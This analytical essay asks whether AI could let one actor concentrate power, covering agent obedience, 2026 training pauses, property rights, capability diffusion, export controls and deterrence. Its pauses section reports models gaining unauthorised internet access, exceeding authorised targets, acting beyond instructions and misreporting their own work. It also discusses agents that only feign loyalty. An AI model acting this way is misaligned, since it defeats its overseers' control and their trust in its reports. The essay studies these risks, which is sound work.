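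Obedience can also make the theft of credentials more damaging. A human guard might recognise that an order comes from an intruder and refuse it, whereas an agent that obeys anyone with the right credentials would work for the intruder. Owners who replace staff with obedient agents to remove the risk of disloyalty would therefore have to spend more on protecting the systems used to give orders.

Someone who used AI to seize power would find it especially hard to control the AI agents involved. He would have to trust them with the takeover while bypassing the people who could have monitored them. If the agents only appeared loyal, he would find out after removing everyone who could help him. An AI system that held compute for itself would have a similar problem with its own copies, because it would need to know that each copy still shared its goals after they had learned different things.

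### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading US developers, both interrupted their work in 2026 because they could not control their agents well enough. *Path to Astra* (2026) covers OpenAI's August pause, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days. Anthropic announced its own measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

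| Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Cancelled; a successor came out on 17 November |
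| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks |

Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A company that makes such a transfer mainly loses the work those engineers would otherwise have done, and that loss may not appear in a security budget.

The September pause came after a research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. A few days later, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model. Tests had shown that the update could act beyond users' instructions and report inaccurately on its own work (Kapoor, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Concerns*).

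These problems came soon after a very good test result. For the original GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had built an evaluation, informed by the Hugging Face attack, to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. The update that OpenAI withheld was a different model, so its failure is consistent with that result, but it suggests that obedience in one version is weak evidence that the next will obey. The lock-in argument depends on obedience surviving many such replacements.

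The two OpenAI pauses add up to 25 days. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about a seventh of its lead if it stopped completely for that long while the rival carried on. The real loss was probably smaller, because the August pause covered only part of OpenAI's training and Anthropic had interrupted some of its own. Neither company had to stop adding compute, so the pauses may not have changed anyone's share of the world's chips.

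Cancelling the release may have harmed OpenAI more. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an update, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1. Anthropic released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Anthropic had already finished the model, so the pause did not affect when it came out, but OpenAI had no comparable update until November.

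By then OpenAI was competing at the front again. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI also says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models need less computing for demanding tasks. These are a seller's claims about its own product. Investors don't seem to have been put off, though, since OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

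The control problem has persisted since OpenAI resumed training. The company now trains its most capable models without internet access, which could make it harder to teach them tasks that need the live web. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, described new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

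Controlling AI agents has so far been a real burden on the leading developers, but it has not visibly stopped their growth. How often they have to pause matters more than how long any one pause lasts. If OpenAI had to stop training for 25 days every quarter, it would lose more than a quarter of its training time, enough for a rival whose models were easier to control to overtake it. A rival whose models were just as hard to control would have to pause as often or take the risk of continuing.

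### Whether owners would keep their property

An owner of perfectly obedient machines still needs other people to accept that the machines are his. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider a future in which AI and robots can replace all human labour. Income would then go almost entirely to the owners of capital. If large owners also had access to better investments and passed their wealth to their descendants, inequality would grow without limit.

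The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that this follows from the essay's stated premises but doubts several unstated ones. Humans would have to remain the main owners of capital and stay in control of their decisions, and everyone would have to respect property claims indefinitely, however large they became.

A small risk of expropriation makes a big difference over such long periods. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and reinvest everything, one at 10% a year and the other at 8%. The first needs 120 years to own 90% of their combined wealth. If he faces a 1% chance of confiscation each year, he has only a 30% chance of keeping his holding that long.

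Several of the people Mowshowitz quotes think the risk would be much higher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, compares a legal title held against superintelligent AI to a claim written in crayon and waved at the sea. Oliver Habryka points out that property has not survived past changes of this size. Mowshowitz also draws on the researcher Jan Kulveit's argument that once humans contribute neither labour nor military force, they can no longer threaten to withhold either, and they lose control over the state that enforces their titles. The technology analyst Ben Thompson also finds it odd that such capable AI would stay under human control and today's property laws, and expects ideas about property to change if AI brings abundance.

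Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives the best argument on the other side. He sees property rights as a solution to a coordination problem, so they can protect owners who are neither strong nor useful. The other 49 American states could defeat Alaska and take its roughly $1 trillion of wealth. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, and investment would collapse. He proposes giving AI systems property and wages so that they would have the same reason not to rob humans, even after human labour had become worthless.

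His argument protects small holdings better than large ones. Suppose humans own a fraction h of everything, and many equally rich AI systems own the rest. If they take the humans' property and divide it, each system's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − h). But there is now a probability p that others will rob it in turn and leave it with nothing. On average, the theft pays if

(1 − p) / (1 − h) > 1

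which is true whenever p is less than h. If humans own 10% of everything, a 10% risk of later robbery is enough to deter the AI systems. If humans own 90%, nothing less than a 90% risk will do. Economic collapse would add to the deterrent, but the larger the human share, the stronger the temptation remains. The same calculation applies to a single human owner who holds most of the world's capital while everyone else decides whether to respect his claim. To this extent, extreme ownership does limit itself.

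Assadi accepts that a single AI system powerful enough to defeat everyone would not need property law, and neither would a group that could coordinate perfectly. He considers both unlikely, partly because he puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at only 5% to 10%, and partly because even fully rational parties hide information and break promises. His historical examples fit this view. The British did not confiscate all property in India, but the Tasmanians lost everything when they suddenly met a far more powerful society with which they shared no legal system.

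But concentration weakens this protection. Assadi's argument works best when many different AI systems have separate interests and distrust one another. If one company's model did most of the world's work, its copies might coordinate much more easily than rival systems would. Mowshowitz raises a different problem, which is that if AI systems can own capital, they will probably invest better than humans and end up with nearly all of it, even if nobody steals from human owners.

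A government could also take the property by legal means. Mowshowitz expects that voters would heavily tax or confiscate extreme fortunes if they still controlled the state, and that if they didn't control it, whoever did would decide who owned what. An AI company that paid most of a country's taxes could greatly influence its government, but a government with its own loyal AI police could seize the company without its staff's cooperation. Whether the legal owner kept the property would depend on whose orders the police and military systems followed.

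### Obedience that nobody else can check

The most important assumption is that AI systems will keep obeying the same person after he has removed the people who could check them. Reliability in everyday work isn't enough. Cheap monitoring depends on AI monitors that are themselves obedient. Preserving an AI system's goals helps him only if they were the right goals to begin with. Legal ownership of the machines does little for him if the machines that enforce it obey someone else.

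If a holder can verify that kind of obedience, controlling each agent could take almost no effort, and firms and states would lose one of the oldest limits on their power. If he can't, he needs enough independent people and systems to catch a failure, and each of them can also refuse him. The leading developers were in the second position in 2026, when they still needed outside evaluators and human decisions to stop their models.

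## How capability spreads despite protection

Even if a developer's staff and AI agents always obeyed it, competitors would catch up with its models. Capability is harder to hoard than chips, because competitors can copy a model's weights, learn from its answers or work out its method themselves. The leader can slow most of this, but doing so takes money, drives away customers or delays its own work, and some of the spread is beyond its control.

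### Ideas and the people who know them

Leading developers now publish little about how they build their models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. A developer loses little by keeping these details secret, since it gives up some scientific credit and outside help but keeps its customers.

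A finished product shows competitors what is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the models that reason at length before answering, several developers followed with similar models within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. OpenAI could have prevented this only by hiding o1, but then it could not have sold it.

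Researchers who change jobs also take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Pilz and colleagues thought that by 2023 this had become the main way efficiency improvements spread. A leading developer can pay people to stay. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Paying 1,000 researchers $200,000 a year more than they could earn elsewhere would cost $200 million a year, which is little next to the cost of compute. But if 5% of them still left each year, that would be 50 people, and a competitor may need to hire only one or two of them to learn what they know.

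The leader also gets ideas from others, by reading academic papers and hiring from smaller laboratories, so Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a follower with the complete recipe would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep improving during that time.

### Distillation

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because only followers have a better model to learn from. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition test. After training on R1's outputs, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold. Many Chinese and open-model developers have roughly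 ten times less compute than the leaders.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might generate. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The figures come from a company accusing its competitors, and they don't show how much the copying improved anyone's model.

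Copying on this scale is cheap compared with training a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, although about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost $2 million. If Anthropic charged ten times as much, the same tokens would cost a copier $20 million, but Anthropic would lose many ordinary customers. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, and leading models have since become more expensive to train.

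Stricter checks on customers also burden honest ones. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches every fraudulent account but also flags 1% of honest ones. The detector would flag about 100,000 honest accounts, about four for every fraudulent one.

The most reliable defence is to keep the best model for internal use or sell it only to selected customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If withholding its best model cut that by a tenth, the company would lose more than $6.5 billion a year that could have paid for compute. A state could bear such a loss more easily, because it can pay for chips out of taxes. An AI system that held compute for its own purposes might have no customers to lose, but it would need some other income.

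### Stolen and published weights

Preventing theft completely would require the top security levels, which slow research and restrict service. Without that protection, a thief may get a model's full capability at once, but only for one version. That copy soon falls behind unless the thief can also improve it or steal the next version.

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model once that happens. A leader can keep its own weights private, but to stop a competitor from publishing a model nearly as good, it would have to buy the competitor or persuade every government with a capable developer on its territory to ban such releases.

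Some developers have moved towards publishing their models and others away from it. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but the company has since moved towards closed ones. The Chinese company Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek published R1. The supply of strong open models therefore depends on a few companies' business plans and on their governments, and it could shrink even if the leader does nothing.

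### Why cheaper training helps everyone

Even if no one published, leaked or stole anything, a given capability would become cheaper to build. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Costs fall because newer chips provide more computation per dollar and improved algorithms need less computation for the same result.

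They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money invested in training compute, f_h converts the money into computing operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, with two consequences. The access effect is that reaching a given performance takes less money, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys higher performance, which helps the largest spender as well.

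If chips and algorithms together become 3.9 times as efficient each year, a capability that costs $100 million to train today will cost $26 million in a year and about $110,000 in five. An actor with $1 million could reproduce it after about three years and four months. By then, $100 million would buy the leader 100 times as much effective compute as it does today, so the leader would probably have capabilities that the smaller actor lacks. The leader is also likely to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

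Smaller actors catch up when useful performance has a ceiling, because the performance effect fades near it while the access effect continues. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on them now achieves almost nothing. But in zero-sum competition, such as financial trading or lawsuits, a tiny advantage may still win nearly everything. Leaders have also been widening the gap by raising their spending faster than others and keeping their best algorithms private.

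A leader can't stop others from gaining capability through better chips and published research, because it doesn't control progress in either. Withholding its own improvements slows others but doesn't stop them.

### Whether a fixed budget is enough

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a developer with a small fixed budget will eventually have models almost as good as the leader's. They measure quality by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss falls with effective compute C (computing operations, adjusted for better algorithms) as

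L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower. The leader and the small developer both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, while the small developer always spends $1,000. If both start at $1,000, or about 10^20 operations, the gap between their losses after t years is roughly

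0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t)

It starts at zero, peaks at 0.20 after about 3.3 years and falls to 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is by then spending about $340 million. With an older estimate of how loss depends on compute, it does not peak for nearly a decade.

After 20 years the gap is 0.01, but by then the leader would have to spend over $100 trillion on a single model, about as much as the world economy produces in a year. The leader's spending must therefore stop growing much sooner, which is a separate reason to expect small developers to catch up.

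Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence in data on real models. Models sold at a fixed low price had been catching up with the best ones on a test of knowledge and reasoning, but for models of a fixed size, the gap looked constant or growing. The researchers are also unsure whether their result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, because such models aren't limited to imitating human text.

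Whether the small developer is catching up also depends on whether differences or ratios matter. After ten years, its loss is 0.10 above the floor and the leader's is 0.014 above. The difference is less than half its peak, but the leader's loss above the floor is now a seventh of the small developer's, down from about half at the peak.

### Why the choice of measure decides the answer

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general test. All three people who made the 2025 argument co-wrote the paper, which finds that their earlier conclusion holds for only some measures of capability.

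They consider measures P(C) that are smooth and never fall as effective training compute C grows. A measure is "meek" if, for every starting amount C₀ and every pair of yearly growth factors b > a > 1,

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

In other words, the gap disappears in the long run, no matter how much faster the leader's compute grows. The paper calls a measure "mighty" if it fails this condition.

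Their first theorem is that every measure with an upper bound is meek, because both developers' scores rise towards the same limit and the gap between them shrinks to zero. Their second theorem covers measures without an upper bound, provided that the slope of P against log log C eventually only rises or only falls. Such a measure is meek if and only if P(C)/log log C tends to zero, which means that it grows more slowly than log log C.

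Hardly any useful measure grows as slowly as log log C, where C is compute. Squaring compute, from 10^25 operations to 10^50, adds only 0.69 to log log C. If a measure grows like log log C, the gap between leader and follower approaches a constant, whereas if it grows like log C, the gap widens every year. This is because log(b^t × C₀) is t log b + log C₀, so the ratio of the leader's log C to the follower's tends to log b/log a, where b and a are the yearly growth factors of their compute. Taking logarithms again turns this fixed ratio into a fixed difference. The classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though convergence takes longer.

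A task with many steps can show both outcomes. Suppose an AI agent fails if it makes a mistake at any step, and the leader's and follower's agents both start with a 1% error rate per step. With each generation of models, the follower's error rate halves and the leader's falls to a quarter of its previous value. With the growth rates in the 2025 argument, a generation would last a little over three years if errors fall in proportion to avoidable loss. The table shows each agent's chance of completing a 100-step task and the length of task it completes half the time.

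| Generation | Leader's success on 100 steps | Follower's success on 100 steps | Leader's 50% task length | Follower's 50% task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| 1 | 78% | 61% | 277 | 138 |
| 2 | 94% | 78% | 1,109 | 277 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 94% | 17,700 | 1,109 |
| 6 | 99.98% | 98.5% | 284,000 | 4,400 |

The leader's advantage in success rate on 100-step tasks shrinks from 17 percentage points to 1.5, because success can't exceed 100%. Task length has no such limit, so the same error rates give the leader an advantage there that grows from twofold to 64-fold. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, which would change the numbers in both columns, but scores on any measure with a ceiling would still converge.

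A customer who needs a model to complete 100-step tasks reliably will eventually have no reason to pay for the leader's model, but one who wants to automate projects lasting years will keep paying. Some dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, may do most of their harm once a model passes a fixed threshold, and those abilities will reach small developers. The number of targets an attacker can hit at once has no such threshold, so the largest holder of compute may keep its advantage there.

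Most people who worry about concentration worry about what a leader could do to opponents. Games show how much a leader's advantage depends on the opponent. In a standard rating model, a player of strength x beats one of strength y with probability x/(x + y). If a human champion has a strength of 1, a follower's AI 1,000 and a leader's AI 100,000, both AIs beat the champion almost every time (99.9% and 99.999%), but the leader's AI also beats the follower's in 99% of their games.

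The theorems concern the very long run. On a meek measure, the gap normally widens before it closes, and a leader could do something irreversible in the meantime. Fogelson and colleagues also assume that all developers share progress in algorithms and hardware. If leaders keep more of that progress private, convergence takes longer but still happens eventually, as long as some shared progress continues.

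### How far behind open models are

The lag between open-weight and closed models is the best public measure of how long a leading capability stays exclusive. For January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines many tests. Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up if the older closed model isn't significantly better. If the open model must score strictly higher, the lag is six months. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

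The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, matched the best closed models from February on short tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it did as well as a closed model from the previous November.

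More recent figures are at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the leading open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In September, open models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly. The tests differ, so these figures don't show that the lag has grown since July, but they give no sign that it is disappearing.

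Epoch AI warns that its estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* describes a bias that could make such estimates too high. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky score, and if testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models will get more of the lucky scores.

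The lag is too short for open developers to have relied on fixed budgets alone. At the growth rates Fogelson and colleagues use, a developer whose budget never grew would progress at about 55% of the leader's pace. If it had matched the leader in March 2023, it would have been about 17 months behind by May 2026. The actual lag was four months, so open developers must have increased their spending, copied from the leaders or found better methods. Staying close is expensive, and they could fall further behind if they lost funding or access to closed models.

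### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. For the same lag, the gap in capability is wider when progress is faster. If capability doubles every d months, a leader that is L months ahead is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. With a lag of four months, the ratio is about 1.5 if capability doubles every seven months and 2 if it doubles every four.

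This may have happened in 2026. AISI found that open models trailed the leaders by fewer months than before. But in April two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows a similar contrast on another index. In June, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models, although it was probably the best open model when it was released.

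Power also depends on how many copies of a model an actor can run. The leader usually has more chips, but open models can be much cheaper to use. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro on short hacking tasks that both always solved. At the developers' advertised prices, it put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro. Real costs may vary, but these figures imply that an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model. More attempts don't help with tasks that the cheaper model can't do at all, and V4-Pro got less far than Opus 4.5 in an attack on a simulated company network.

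For some purposes, a model several months old is good enough. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A stronger closed model doesn't protect those users unless someone uses it to get the fixes to them faster.

A short lag also lowers the value of protecting a model. Suppose exclusive use of its best model earns a developer an extra $1 billion a month, and competitors will match the model in four months anyway. If someone steals the weights on the day of release, the developer loses at most $4 billion. With a lag of two years, it could lose $24 billion. When capability spreads quickly by other routes, a firm has less reason to pay for the strictest security, so defence costs are less likely to stop it from growing.

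### Keeping chips from a rival

States try to slow the spread of capability by controlling chips. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. By one estimate, they smuggled more than 100,000 chips in 2024. If each was about as fast as an H100, together they equal about a tenth of the compute that Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025. That many chips could equip one strong laboratory, though they amount to only 0.5% of the world's total compute.

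Export controls become harder to enforce as they succeed, because scarcity raises the price smugglers can charge. Suppose a chip costs a smuggler $30,000 and sells for $45,000 in China. Ignoring fines and other costs, smuggling is profitable unless the authorities seize more than a third of shipments. If tighter enforcement makes chips scarcer and the price rises to $60,000, the authorities have to seize more than half. Fines and prison sentences reduce the share they need to seize, but they then have to find and convict the people involved.

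Inspections may still be cheap compared with the hardware at stake. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips are worth $3 billion. If an extra $100 million of inspections stopped half of them from reaching a rival, the state would spend about seven cents per dollar of hardware blocked. The state pays for the inspections and chipmakers lose the sales, while a developer in the leading country benefits without bearing either cost, unless the government asks it to help.

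Chinese developers can also get around the controls by renting chips through cloud companies, and China could catch up in chip production. The production gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, according to Epoch AI, but Epoch AI is much less certain about later years and expects China's chances to improve over time. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

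Fogelson and colleagues' reasoning implies that if a rival's hardware and algorithms keep improving, chip controls can only delay its progress towards a capability that has an upper bound. If the capability has no upper bound, the controls can preserve a lead for much longer, as long as the gap in compute lasts. Export controls are therefore less useful to a government that wants to prevent a rival from ever designing a particular weapon than to one that wants to stay ahead in a contest between the two countries' AI systems.

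## Resistance from rivals, suppliers and governments

A country that keeps chips from its rivals also gives them a reason to work together against it. When one state looks likely to dominate, others form alliances against it, build up their own strength and copy its methods, which scholars of international relations call balancing. If companies and governments responded to an AI leader in the same way, the leader's defence cost would depend on its share of the world's compute as well as on how much it holds.

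Rivals gain a new reason to unite against a holder of compute only if it outgrows the rest. A holder that grows only as fast as everyone else becomes a more valuable target for theft, but no more dominant. Rivals uniting against a leader could therefore limit its share even while the world's compute grows rapidly.

### How opposition changes as a leader grows

Suppose a leader has 40% of the world's compute and four rivals have 15% each. The leader is well ahead of any one rival, but any three together have 45%, more than the leader. If two of the four side with the leader, that coalition has 70% and the other two rivals have 30%.

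Rivals probably become more alarmed as a leader grows. In the table, they commit a fraction of their resources equal to the square of the leader's share. This rule is invented, but it illustrates a problem common to many such rules.

| Leader's share | Fraction of their resources that rivals commit | Total opposition, as a share of the world's resources | Opposition per 100 units the leader holds |
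|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.9% | 9 |
| 25% | 6% | 4.7% | 19 |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 25 |
| 75% | 56% | 14.1% | 19 |
| 90% | 81% | 8.1% | 9 |

The pressure from rivals on each unit the leader holds is greatest when the leader has half the total. After that it falls, because the rivals have fewer resources to resist with, however determined they are. For the pressure to keep rising until the leader had 90%, the fraction of their resources that rivals commit would have to grow as the tenth power of the leader's share. In that case, they would commit only 0.1% of their resources when the leader already had half the total.

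Rivals also have to agree on who pays. Suppose a campaign against the leader costs $1 billion and is worth $750 million to each of four rivals. Together they would gain $2 billion, but a rival that paid for the whole campaign would lose $250 million, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

### How balancing worked in earlier state systems

Balancing has a good reputation because of modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon's France and, twice, Germany. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies to test whether it works elsewhere. They include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities' response to Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

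They counted an alliance as balancing only if it aimed to check the state that might dominate the whole system. An alliance with that state against a local enemy counted as bandwagoning, or joining the stronger side. They looked at how states behaved as well as who won, in case states had tried to balance and lost.

The outcome was hegemony "over and over again", meaning one state came to control the foreign policy of others across much of the system. In China, for example, states fought one another for more than four centuries until Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BCE.

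Kaufman and colleagues draw on several explanations for such failures. Distant states leave the fighting to the rising power's neighbours, which may be too weak to resist it. States can struggle to tell which rival is the real threat, and an alliance against one can help another become dominant. Weak or greedy states join the likely winner. Europe may have avoided domination by a single state partly because new powers, notably Russia and the United States, entered from its edges. Young cloud companies and Chinese developers could similarly limit concentration in AI if they can get enough chips.

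The cases are good evidence against relying on balancing to happen by itself. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva post summarising its author's *World Politics* review of four books on the subject, concludes that strong versions of the theory can't survive the evidence, and that a weak version survives only if it separates states' efforts to balance from the prediction that a balance will result. But the cases don't show how often balancing would fail in conflicts over AI. An ancient conqueror gained land, taxpayers and soldiers with each victory, whereas a company can't lawfully seize a competitor's data centres, although it may be able to buy them.

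### Whether dominance becomes more expensive

The political scientist Robert Gilpin expected dominant states to keep rising and then declining. In his 1981 book *War and Change in World Politics*, he argued that expansion is profitable at first, because a larger state can spread the cost of security more widely and tax more land. Later, each new gain costs more and brings in less. The state's power weakens with distance from home, conquered peoples can cost more to govern than they pay in taxes, and other states learn its military and economic techniques.

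This can take a very long time. Suppose protecting its position costs a leader 10% of its income, and the cost grows 5% a year while its income grows 3%. The cost would take about 120 years to equal its whole income.

Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, asks why balancing and rising costs stopped would-be conquerors in early modern Europe but not in ancient China. She argues that a determined state can overcome both. It can divide its opponents by offering some of them rewards, use deception to win without expensive battles, and reform its own administration so that each conquest helps pay for the next. Each state that joins the leader then makes resistance less attractive to the rest, so bandwagoning reinforces itself.

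An AI leader might avoid some of the costs Gilpin described. Its models work as well abroad as at home, and a company doesn't have to govern the customers it wins. Obedient AI agents might also run a conquered territory cheaply. But the spread of techniques is as much a problem for AI leaders as it was for empires, since open models trail the best closed ones by only months.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

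Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and expect that if one state tried to gain sole control of it, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their scenario a state seeks control, although private companies own most of the data centres that its rivals would attack.

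Rivals could begin with covert operations to spoil a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and then bomb data centres. As a last resort, they could attack targets unrelated to AI. The threat is meant to deter a state from starting a project that it expects to lose before completion. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, but under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) rivals would strike before the project succeeded. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

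For the threat to work, rivals must be able to see what the leader is doing, reach its facilities and convince it that they would act. Hendrycks and Khoja think that well-resourced states can already spy on most laboratories, whose security is lax. They also think that leading data centres would be hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. They expect rivals to be willing to act because no state could trust another's promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

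Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) argue that a leader could protect itself from sabotage, but that this would take a lot of time and effort and make its AI less competitive. The threat of sabotage would therefore hold the leader back even if nobody carried it out. Proponents also want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney says in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a government that favoured MAIM might choose not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. But weaker security that reassured a rival could also help a third country steal the model.

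### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) were early critics of the proposal. One objection in their RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, is that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or rivals destroy it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. The more the state expects to gain from success, the less reason it has. If it would gain ten times as much from success as it would lose through sabotage, and it decides by the average outcome, it will carry on unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 91% chance of working.

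Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats their doubts about whether such attacks are possible. He writes that neither the United States nor China would know when to attack, or could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also expects both to watch each other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage would delay an AI project without stopping it. Engineers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. A country whose compute triples every year would make up an 11% loss in about six weeks. In war games the essay describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed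 AI work on both sides but never halted it.

Hendrycks has suggested that fully automated AI research, for example, should trigger an attack. MIRI objects that this leaves very little time to respond, and that AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold adds that a rival could count every chip and still miss an important new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior US officials in January 2025. A government could also mistakenly attack a data centre that was only preparing to sell ordinary cloud services.

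Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have said, without specifying a threshold, that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has yet taken down the US power grid. Small attacks could show a state what its rivals won't tolerate, and if it continued anyway, it would have to divert money from research to protection.

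Their reply about vague triggers is convincing, but it doesn't answer the objection that sabotage may do too little damage. A state that expects to recover from sabotage in six weeks may not care exactly what would provoke it.

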